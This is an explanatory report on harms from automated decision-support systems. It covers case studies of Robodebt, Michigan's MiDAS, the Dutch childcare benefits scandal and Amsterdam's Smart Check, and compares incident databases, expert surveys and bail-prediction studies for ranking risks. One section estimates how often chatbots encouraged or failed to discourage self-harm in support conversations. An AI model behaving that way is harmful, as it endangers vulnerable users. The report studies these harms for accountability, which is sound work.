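| While she was on the benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$800 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$500 | A$150 |
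| Total overpayment | A$0 | A$4,550 |

Averaging income works for people with steady pay, but many benefit recipients have casual or intermittent jobs. Justice Murphy wrote in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that this should have been obvious to the senior public servants and ministers in charge. Professor Whiteford analysed government data for the later inquiry. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls warning about the method in 2017 and thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

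A gap between the two figures might have justified an inquiry, but the government required the person to explain it and decided that they owed the money if they didn't provide enough information. It then took repayments out of later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and used private debt collectors. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

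Several people could have stopped the scheme before it began. Justice Beach quotes the Royal Commission's account at length in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to use actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the draft Cabinet proposal stated that the plan needed no new legislation and would not change how officials assessed income. The commission called the second statement false. It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice had apparently reversed.

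The next opportunity came when people appealed. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* records Bill Shorten, a minister in the next government, telling Parliament that the commission had counted 424 cases in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging. Shorten was attacking his political opponents, but the court also refers to "numerous" such decisions. The government at the time neither changed its method nor appealed. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. Instead, claimants could escape their debts without the public learning that the method was unlawful.

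Judges have differed over how much officials knew. When Murphy approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful. He thought a "stuff-up" was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants' lawyers, who added a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to its illegality. Beach considered that claim stronger for the period from 2017 than for 2015, but the government settled, so no court has ruled on it.

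The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) has also reinvestigated six people whom the Royal Commission referred to it. An Independent Australia opinion piece, *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, criticises the NACC for hearing 39 witnesses in private and says that reporting on the result all but exonerated Morrison.

Under the 2026 settlement, about 125,000 people will share A$475 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). After the litigation funder takes its A$35 million, the average is roughly A$3,500 each. Claimants who repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750 without further proof. Those who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for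 an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The last payments are due by July 2028. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government plans a law to exempt all the payments from tax and benefit income tests.

SBS News puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The package that included it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

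### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide fraud cases. If the system found a discrepancy in a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire with ten days to reply, and it could record fraud if the reply was late or unsatisfactory. It also searched six years of old claims, so some people had to account for benefits received as far back as 2007.

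The 93% error rate usually cited for MiDAS covers only some of its fraud findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state had reviewed only some of them. The 93% applied to findings that no human had checked, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The state had by then confirmed more than 20,000 false findings, which at a 93% error rate implies about 22,000 reviewed cases, fewer than half of the total. A lawyer in the case expected more than 35,000 people to have their findings reversed. If all of those came from the 53,633, the overall error rate would still be around 65%.

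An error rate of 93% is a precision of 7%, in the terms used for the example benefit office. A list on which 7% of the claims were fraudulent could still be a reasonable place for an investigator to start. The agency's worst mistake was to treat the claims on such a list as proven fraud.

The agency should have spotted the problem early from the results of appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state audit showing that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. This is not a reliable error rate for all cases, because people who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify people properly, so they couldn't appeal in time.

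The agency was under financial pressure when it chose the system. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3%, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024). A January 2017 audit of the agency was at least the fifth critical one since 2011, the Associated Press (2017) reported, though the auditors' complaints covered much more than fraud findings.

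In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people whose money it had taken without due process. The Michigan Supreme Court had already ruled that they were entitled to compensation. The victims waited nearly nine years for the settlement, and Michigan Public (2022) reports that it left out some of those wrongly accused. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

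### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of inaccuracy. An official then handled the high-risk applications, and a report sent to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024) says that the payment depended on that official's conclusion.

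The model used nationality as an input, but nationality also affected decisions in other ways, so switching off the model would not have ended the discrimination. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax authority still held records of dual nationality for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, though it should have deleted them in 2014. The data protection regulator found that inspectors had used second nationality in deciding which families to investigate, and it fined the authority €2.7 million (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021).

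Poorer families also came under more suspicion. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports that households with incomes below €20,000 received 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores. The figure would mean more alongside the share of all applicants who were that poor, but the tax authority admitted that people on low incomes were more likely to get a high score.

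The scores affected who was investigated, and the recovery rules determined how much a mistake cost them. For years the tax authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. If a family received €10,000 towards childcare and couldn't prove that it had paid the last €500 of its own share, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. A paperwork error could therefore ruin a family, even if the model had correctly flagged an inaccuracy in the application.

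Parents appealed, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the strict interpretation until 2019. The head of the data protection regulator later accused the court of discrimination and called its rulings against the parents "of an unprecedented seriousness", as DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports. Unlike the Australian government, which ignored cases that claimants had won, the Dutch tax authority could say that the courts supported it.

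The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros each. It stopped using the model in July 2020 because it broke data protection law, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The government has promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each, but BTW Media cautions that the government's progress figures don't prove that every family has received full redress.

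A parliamentary inquiry blamed much more than the model. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), it concluded that those in power had been "blind to people, blind to justice", and that MPs and the press had helped create a hype. It also warned that the same thing could happen again. In its annual report for 2023, the regulator said that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling.

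### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

Amsterdam's welfare department knew this history when it built Smart Check, a model to help decide which social assistance applications needed further investigation. According to the city's public register, the model learned from historical data and used 15 pieces of information about an application. The city analysed the model for bias before using it on real applicants. It also consulted the Participatieraad, a citizen council on work and income. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's input as valuable.

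The city revised the model after the first tests showed bias. It then claimed in its register entry that the new version treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost every sensitive characteristic, including age, country of birth and nationality. It also claimed that the model was better than a member of staff at picking out applications worth investigating. The city made these claims before it had completed its pilot with live applications.

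The pilot didn't bear them out. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants, and published their investigation in 2025. According to a summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women. City officials concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective enough and dropped it.

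A model that passes a test on old records can still fail on new applicants. The old records cover only people whom staff chose to investigate, which is the selective labels problem again, and the applicants may have changed since. Pilots are also often too small to measure fairness precisely. Suppose a pilot included 100 men and 100 women who didn't need investigating, and the model wrongly flagged 30 of the men and 40 of the women. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Chance could also hide a real gap of that size during testing.

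Careful design was therefore not enough to make the model work, but it did limit the damage. The city had said in advance that it would use the pilot to decide whether the new method was better for residents, and it ended the pilot when it found that the method was not. A wrong flag led to further investigation rather than directly to a debt. On this evidence, the city's willingness to abandon the system protected applicants better than its effort to remove the system's bias.

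After the city dropped the model, staff went back to choosing cases themselves, which may still be unfair. The city's own analysis had suggested that staff treated groups less equally than the model did in testing. That analysis may have been as unreliable as the other early results, but if it was right, some applicants are no better off without the model.

### Who had to prove what

The table compares what happened after each system raised a suspicion.

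| | What followed a flag | What happened to appeals | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The claimant had to explain the gap | Claimants won, but the rulings stayed unpublished | About 433,000 |
| MiDAS | The claimant had to answer a questionnaire | Many people didn't hear in time | More than 20,000 confirmed false findings |
| Dutch childcare benefit | An official reviewed the case and the parent had to prove the costs | The highest court backed the authority | Tens of thousands of parents |
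| Smart Check | An official investigated | The city ended the pilot | Applicants in the pilot |

In the three scandals, the government accused people on weak evidence and left them to disprove the accusations. Failing to reply counted against them, although it proves very little. An innocent person may not reply because she has moved house, can't get payslips from an employer that has closed, or doesn't understand the letter. Murphy noted that many people on benefits are vulnerable and poorly equipped to challenge a debt, so a rule that treats silence as proof of guilt is harshest on those least able to respond.

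A simple formula shows how much this matters:

wrongful debts = people flagged × share flagged wrongly × share of those who can't clear themselves

An agency can do a great deal to protect people without improving its software. In an invented example, an agency flags 10,000 people, 60% of them wrongly, and half of the innocent ones can't clear themselves, so it imposes 3,000 wrongful debts. A model with half the error rate would cut that to 1,500. If the agency kept the bad model but had its staff get records from employers before demanding any money, and they missed only 10% of the errors, there would be 600. Staff who approved the flags without checking them would do much worse, as the evidence on human review suggests.

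Compensation can repeat the problem. One Robodebt claimant objected that the settlement required victims to prove harm from a time when they couldn't afford to see a doctor or keep evidence. Another pointed out that people hadn't needed to register for the first settlement, and that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register for the second. Beach approved the settlement anyway, partly because most claimants can choose a fixed payment that requires little or no proof. Still, 125,000 people registered, less than a third of the number who received an unlawful debt.

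### Was the technology to blame?

Robodebt produced 433,000 unlawful debts using division rather than a neural network, and anyone who saw the method written down could have checked it by hand. Publishing the simple rule would probably have exposed it sooner. But simplicity by itself protected nobody, because the people who got the letters didn't know the rule, and those who did know it ignored the objections.

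Because the formula's three terms multiply, there would have been no wrongful debts if any of them had been zero, so there is no single answer to how much of the harm was due to technology. It is more useful to ask what automation added, which in Australia was mainly volume. The Royal Commission's account refers to earlier averaging by the same department, but the automated scheme produced unlawful debts for an average of about 8,000 people a month, which officials could hardly have matched by hand. Automation also removed staff who might have noticed that a debt made no sense.

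In the Dutch case, by contrast, the model helped determine which families were subjected to the harsh rules. Ignoring nationality would have changed which families came under suspicion, but it would not have helped a family that still received an all-or-nothing demand.

Politics and ignored warnings best explain why the schemes lasted. The Royal Commission thought it was apparent by the start of 2017 that Robodebt was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then, with nearly two-thirds of the scheme's life still to come. By that time, ministers had promised savings and a crackdown on cheats, and Morrison had called himself a "welfare cop". The commission found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister from 2016, used information about benefit recipients in the media in a way that discouraged criticism, and called this an abuse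 of power.

Savings targets made the errors harder to see. If an agency judges a debt-recovery scheme by the money it brings in, a wrongful debt that somebody pays counts as a success. A higher error rate can then improve the measured results until the courts make the government refund the money.

The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) roughly indicate where it saw the causes. Two of the 57 are about automated decisions. In these, the commission proposed giving people a clear way to seek a review, opening the rules and algorithms to independent experts, and considering a body to audit such systems. Two more cover data exchanges with the tax office. Thirteen deal with government lawyers, including one that would stop departments from leaving inconvenient legal advice in draft, and another recommendation would have important tribunal decisions published.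 The government has accepted 56 of the 57 in full or in principle. The list is hard to reconcile with the idea that better software would have prevented the scandal. However, counting recommendations doesn't measure how much each cause contributed, and a commission led by a former judge may be quicker to notice legal failures than technical ones.

### Scandals are a biased sample

These cases are famous because they went badly wrong, which limits what we can infer from them. All three scandals involved political pressure, but many other schemes may have faced just as much and worked tolerably well, and those would not have led to a public inquiry. Measuring how much pressure raises the risk would require comparing these cases with benefit systems chosen for reasons other than failure. Journalists picked Smart Check because the city had tried unusually hard and was willing to disclose its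 data, so it is only a partial exception.

Inquiries are also more likely to find failures that left written records. An ignored legal opinion is still in the files years later, but there may be no record that an official gradually stopped checking a model's advice or came to share its bias. Officials handled the flagged cases in the Dutch scandal, so such changes could have contributed to it without appearing in the findings.

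All four systems dealt with public benefits, where people receive a letter, know that they have lost money and can sometimes go to court. Auditors and parliaments can also demand records. In other fields, people may not know they have been harmed. Job applicants whom a screening tool ranks too low get the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants, and insurance customers see a price without knowing what they would have paid under a fairer model. The patients who missed out on extra care because of the algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied received no notice that they could dispute.

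## Attempts to rank the mechanisms

Public scandals are a biased sample, so researchers have tried to compare risks more systematically by coding texts, collecting press reports and surveying experts. These methods show what people notice or fear better than they show how much harm each mechanism does.

### What a ranking would have to measure

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ISO 31000 standard for risk management recommends ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact, which is how often something goes wrong multiplied by how bad it is. For advice, it also matters whether anyone can undo the harm, how long it goes unnoticed, and what would have happened without the advice.

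Suppose the example benefit office has two faults. Its model has a badly chosen target, and its reviewers approve some flags without checking them.

| | Wrong target | Unchecked flags |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed each year | 400 | 20 |
| Harm to each person | Payment one week late | Eviction |
| Years before anyone notices | 5 | 1 |
| Total harm | 2,000 late payments | 20 evictions |

The wrong target harms 100 times as many people. It does more harm overall only if 100 late payments are worse than one eviction, which is a moral judgment that people can't settle with data. Most people would probably consider the evictions worse, partly because an evicted family may never get its home back, while a late payment eventually arrives.

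Comparing the model with unaided staff could change the order again. If staff delayed 500 honest claims a year by a week before the office had a model, the office now delays 100 fewer, even though the model has the wrong target. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a full analysis must subtract the harm that AI prevents.

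The mechanisms' shares of the harm also need not add up to 100%, because correcting any one of several mistakes may be enough to prevent a harm such as the wrongful debts in the public scandals.

### Counting what people write about

In *Ethical Risk Factors and Mechanisms in Artificial Intelligence Decision Making*, Guan, Dong and Zhao (2022) tried to map all the main risks and how they interact. They collected academic papers, news reports and web pages in Chinese and English, labelled the ideas in them, and merged the resulting 126 concepts into 22 categories, such as algorithmic discrimination and unclear liability. They set aside a third of the texts and found few new concepts when they coded these later.

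Technical risks, which covered algorithms, data and technology, made up 36.5% of the coded items. Management, decision and social risks together made up 39.6%, and ways of managing risk made up the other 23.9%. Guan and colleagues concluded that technology and management have equal status as sources of ethical risk.

These percentages measure how much attention each topic received in the coded texts. A mechanism that nobody has noticed gets no mentions, however much harm it does, while a single dramatic accident can produce hundreds of articles.

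The balance also depends on how the team sorted the concepts. It put over-reliance on algorithms under algorithm misuse, a technical risk, although automation bias has as much to do with people and their workload as with the technology. It also counted mass unemployment and ecological damage as social risks, though they have little to do with whether an official treated a claimant fairly. The 22 categories are a useful checklist for assessing a new system, but their sizes are little help in deciding what to fix first.

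### A simulation in which governance has to work

Guan and colleagues then simulated how the risks affect each other over six months. In their model, each risk increases the next in a loop that runs from data risk to discrimination, algorithm risk, management risk, decision risk, social risk and back to data risk. Nobody had measured the strength of these links, so the team assigned values based on how earlier publications described the risks.

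If *S* is the level of social risk, substituting the published values into the equations without governance gives

monthly increase in *S* = 0.76 + 0.086 × *S*

In this version, social risk starts at 1, can only rise, and passes 7 by the end of the six months.

The version with governance adds a quantity called the degree of risk management, which also starts at 1. Data leakage equals the rate of technical defects minus this quantity, so leakage starts at 0.0955 − 1, or −0.9045. A negative amount of leakage is meaningless, but the model uses it to calculate the other risks.

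| At the start | Without governance | With governance |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| Algorithmic discrimination risk | 1.47 | −0.45 |
| Monthly change in social risk | +0.85 | −0.08 |

If the team ran the equations as published, social risk falls below zero before the end of the second month. Governance lowers the risks in the model because the equations subtract it from them, and the results would be the same whatever the "risk management" variable was called.

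At least one other equation contradicts its explanation. In the model, the risk of unclear liability equals 0.2 times the rate of consensus among decision-makers, so the risk doubles when consensus rises from 50% to 100%. According to the note beside the equation, more consensus should lower the risk.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real data to compare with their results. Their finding that governance can "effectively block" social risks is therefore an assumption of the model rather than evidence. The proposed links could still suggest questions for research, such as whether agencies that leak more data also discriminate more.

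### What incident databases count

Incident databases record reported events. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review them. Its numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) uses software to find and classify news stories, and listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in September 2026.

A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm, and the OECD applies the term broadly. Its list includes a bank chief's warning about job losses and a forum in Beijing where experts called for talks on AI safety. The software also groups articles about the same event only if they appear within four days of each other. Mengesha and colleagues point out that later coverage may therefore count as a separate event. Such rules account for most of the tenfold difference between the two totals.

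The MIT AI Risk Repository contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, sorted into 24 types. Like Guan's categories, its entries are risks that people have written about, so counting them wouldn't show how often each one occurs. MIT also runs an Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. MIT reports that about half of the incidents were intentional. The largest group involved malicious actors, mostly in fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the systems was to generate deepfake videos. According to MIT's timeline, the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025.

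A falling share of reports doesn't mean that systems fail less often. If 50 of 100 reports concern unreliable systems one year and 50 of 200 do the next, the share halves but the number of reported failures stays the same. A reader who took these figures as a ranking would worry about scammers first and hardly at all about benefit offices or hospitals.

Many of the harms that matter most for decision support are also unlikely to reach a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, realise that an AI system contributed to it, and tell a journalist or someone else who will report it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. The chatbot will probably get an entry, but the credit-scoring model may harm far more people. No single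 applicant has the money to pursue the matter, and the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that harms that build up slowly, such as dependency, are probably under-counted for similar reasons.

The editors' research interests also affect which incidents are recorded. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), database editor Atherton puts 27 of them under scams and impersonation and 25 under political influence. Only eight concern public-sector power, civil rights and automated institutional decisions, and another five employment, pricing and profiling. Atherton warns against treating these groups as measures of frequency. Many of the political entries come from Kosovo because reports about its election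 prompted him to search for earlier cases there. A similar search for errors in benefit offices might have produced a very different roundup.

Each entry also counts once, whatever the scale of the incident. One entry describes scammers who used a fake picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for money. Another describes an automated moderation system on the messaging platform Discord that reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

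### Who or what caused an incident?

The rules for coding incidents can determine whether a person or a machine appears to be at fault. Under a definition the AI Incident Database uses, the cause is human if somebody chose poor training data, and AI if the harm comes from the system's own decisions or actions. The hospital algorithm could fit either category, since people chose to predict cost and the software produced the biased scores. Several failures can also contribute to one harm, as when a benefit claimant loses money because of a bad target, a rushed reviewer and a slow appeal. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* recorded only one main failure per incident, so its totals can't show how often failures combine.

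Severity is harder still to code consistently. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but if people who read the same reports disagree this much, small differences in average severity between types of incident mean very little.

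Companies' financial filings don't fill the gaps. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with the filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents. American law requires the filings to cover risks that matter to investors, so they may leave out harms that cost the company nothing.

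Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they had supplied the system, but in only 24% where they had used another company's system. The sample contains only companies registered with the American securities regulator, so it excludes most hospitals and benefit offices.

### More harm or more use?

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI-related incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that incidents in the first ten months of 2025 had already exceeded the 2024 total. The rise could mean that systems became more dangerous, that more people used them, or that journalists paid more attention. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

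Mengesha and colleagues separated these explanations in conversations where American users sought a chatbot's support about suicide or self-harm. They made rough estimates for all providers from OpenAI's figures and data on how many people use chatbots.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
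| Estimated conversations where the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% |

The estimated number of bad conversations rose by about two-thirds, although each conversation became less likely to go badly. Counting database entries would have suggested a sixfold rise. Although some of the 2025 entries covered many conversations, the database included only a tiny share of the estimated bad conversations. That share is probably larger for dramatic harms than for quiet ones, so the databases can't reliably rank the two.

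The estimates assume that other companies' chatbots and their users behaved like OpenAI's. After accounting for some of this uncertainty, Mengesha's team estimated about a 59% chance that use grew while harm per conversation fell.

### Asking experts

Expert surveys can cover risks that never reach the press. Saeri's team asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 types of risk over three rounds and let them revise their answers after seeing others' reasons. Assuming no new safeguards over the next five years, the experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information.

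Saeri and colleagues state that their figures summarise beliefs, not real-world frequencies. The survey also asked about whole categories of risk across society, on a scale that ran up to more than a million deaths. Its results may help a government set priorities, but it wasn't designed to show whether a hospital manager should spend a limited budget on a better target or on more time for doctors.

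### Could an algorithm have made better bail decisions?

Researchers need to compare decisions on similar cases to find out whether advice improves on human judgment. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, separates the question of whether an algorithm predicts better than a judge from the question of whether judges decide better with its advice. Many claims about biased or superior algorithms are only about the first question.

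The best-known study of that question is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, which used bail cases from New York City. The researchers dealt with the selective labels problem partly by using differences in how often judges release defendants. If cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix.

In a hypothetical example of the method, two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and the algorithm selects the ten of those with the highest predicted risk to be jailed as well.

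| | Released | Missed a court date |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge's choices plus the algorithm's | 80 | 11 |

The algorithm jails as many people as the strict judge, but there are three fewer missed court dates. The lenient judge had released all 90 people the algorithm chose from, so the comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released.

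Kleinberg's team also simulated replacing the judges' rankings altogether. It estimated that the city could have reduced pretrial failures by about a quarter without jailing more people, or jailed about 40% fewer people without more failures. These larger figures depend on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which the researchers estimated from released defendants with similar records. A judge may have jailed someone because of something the records left out, such as a threat made in court. If so, the algorithm would release people more dangerous than their records suggest, and the simulation would exaggerate the algorithm's benefits.

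Judges may also have aims that a prediction leaves out, such as the Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants. The researchers tested other outcomes, including violent crime and racial disparities, but no list of outcomes can cover every legitimate reason for a decision.

The simulation is good evidence that judges make many avoidable prediction errors. It doesn't show what would happen if a court gave judges the algorithm's scores, because the judges could ignore them or follow them selectively.

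### What happened when judges got advice

*Man and Machine* concludes that, in practice, such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. In the Dane County trial, the risk score did not improve the judge's accuracy, and on its own it did no better than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a language model would also have made worse decisions than the judge.

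These results don't contradict the New York study. Kleinberg's model learned from a very large set of local cases, whereas Dane County used a ready-made score, and its judge may have been better than average. A court that buys a risk tool therefore can't assume from the New York figures that the tool will outperform its own judges.

The modest effects also limit how much harm or good a biased score can have done in those courts, because judges' decisions were, on average, nearly the same with the score as without it. But a small average effect can hide larger changes for particular groups. In Kentucky, for example, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants.

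A mechanism's rank depends on the setting and on what happens after the advice arrives, because the same fault could do far more harm in one setting than in another. Robodebt turned false estimates of people's income directly into demands for money, so almost every error in the calculation could become a debt. In medicine, the studies that recorded experts' answers with and without AI found effects ranging from a large net gain to a slight net loss.

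An organisation could rank some of its mechanisms with a fairly simple experiment. Suppose the benefit office has a new model with a better target and enough staff to check half of the flagged claims thoroughly. It could assign claims at random to the old or new model and to a quick or thorough check, then investigate a sample from each group to find wrongful refusals.

| Wrongful refusals per 1,000 honest claims | Quick check | Thorough check |
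|---|---|---|
| Old target | 80 | 20 |
| New target | 40 | 10 |

In this invented result, thorough checks alone prevent 60 wrongful refusals and the new target alone prevents 40. Together they prevent 70 rather than 100, because some claimants would be safe with either. If the office could afford only one, it should choose thorough checks, unless the new target cost much less.
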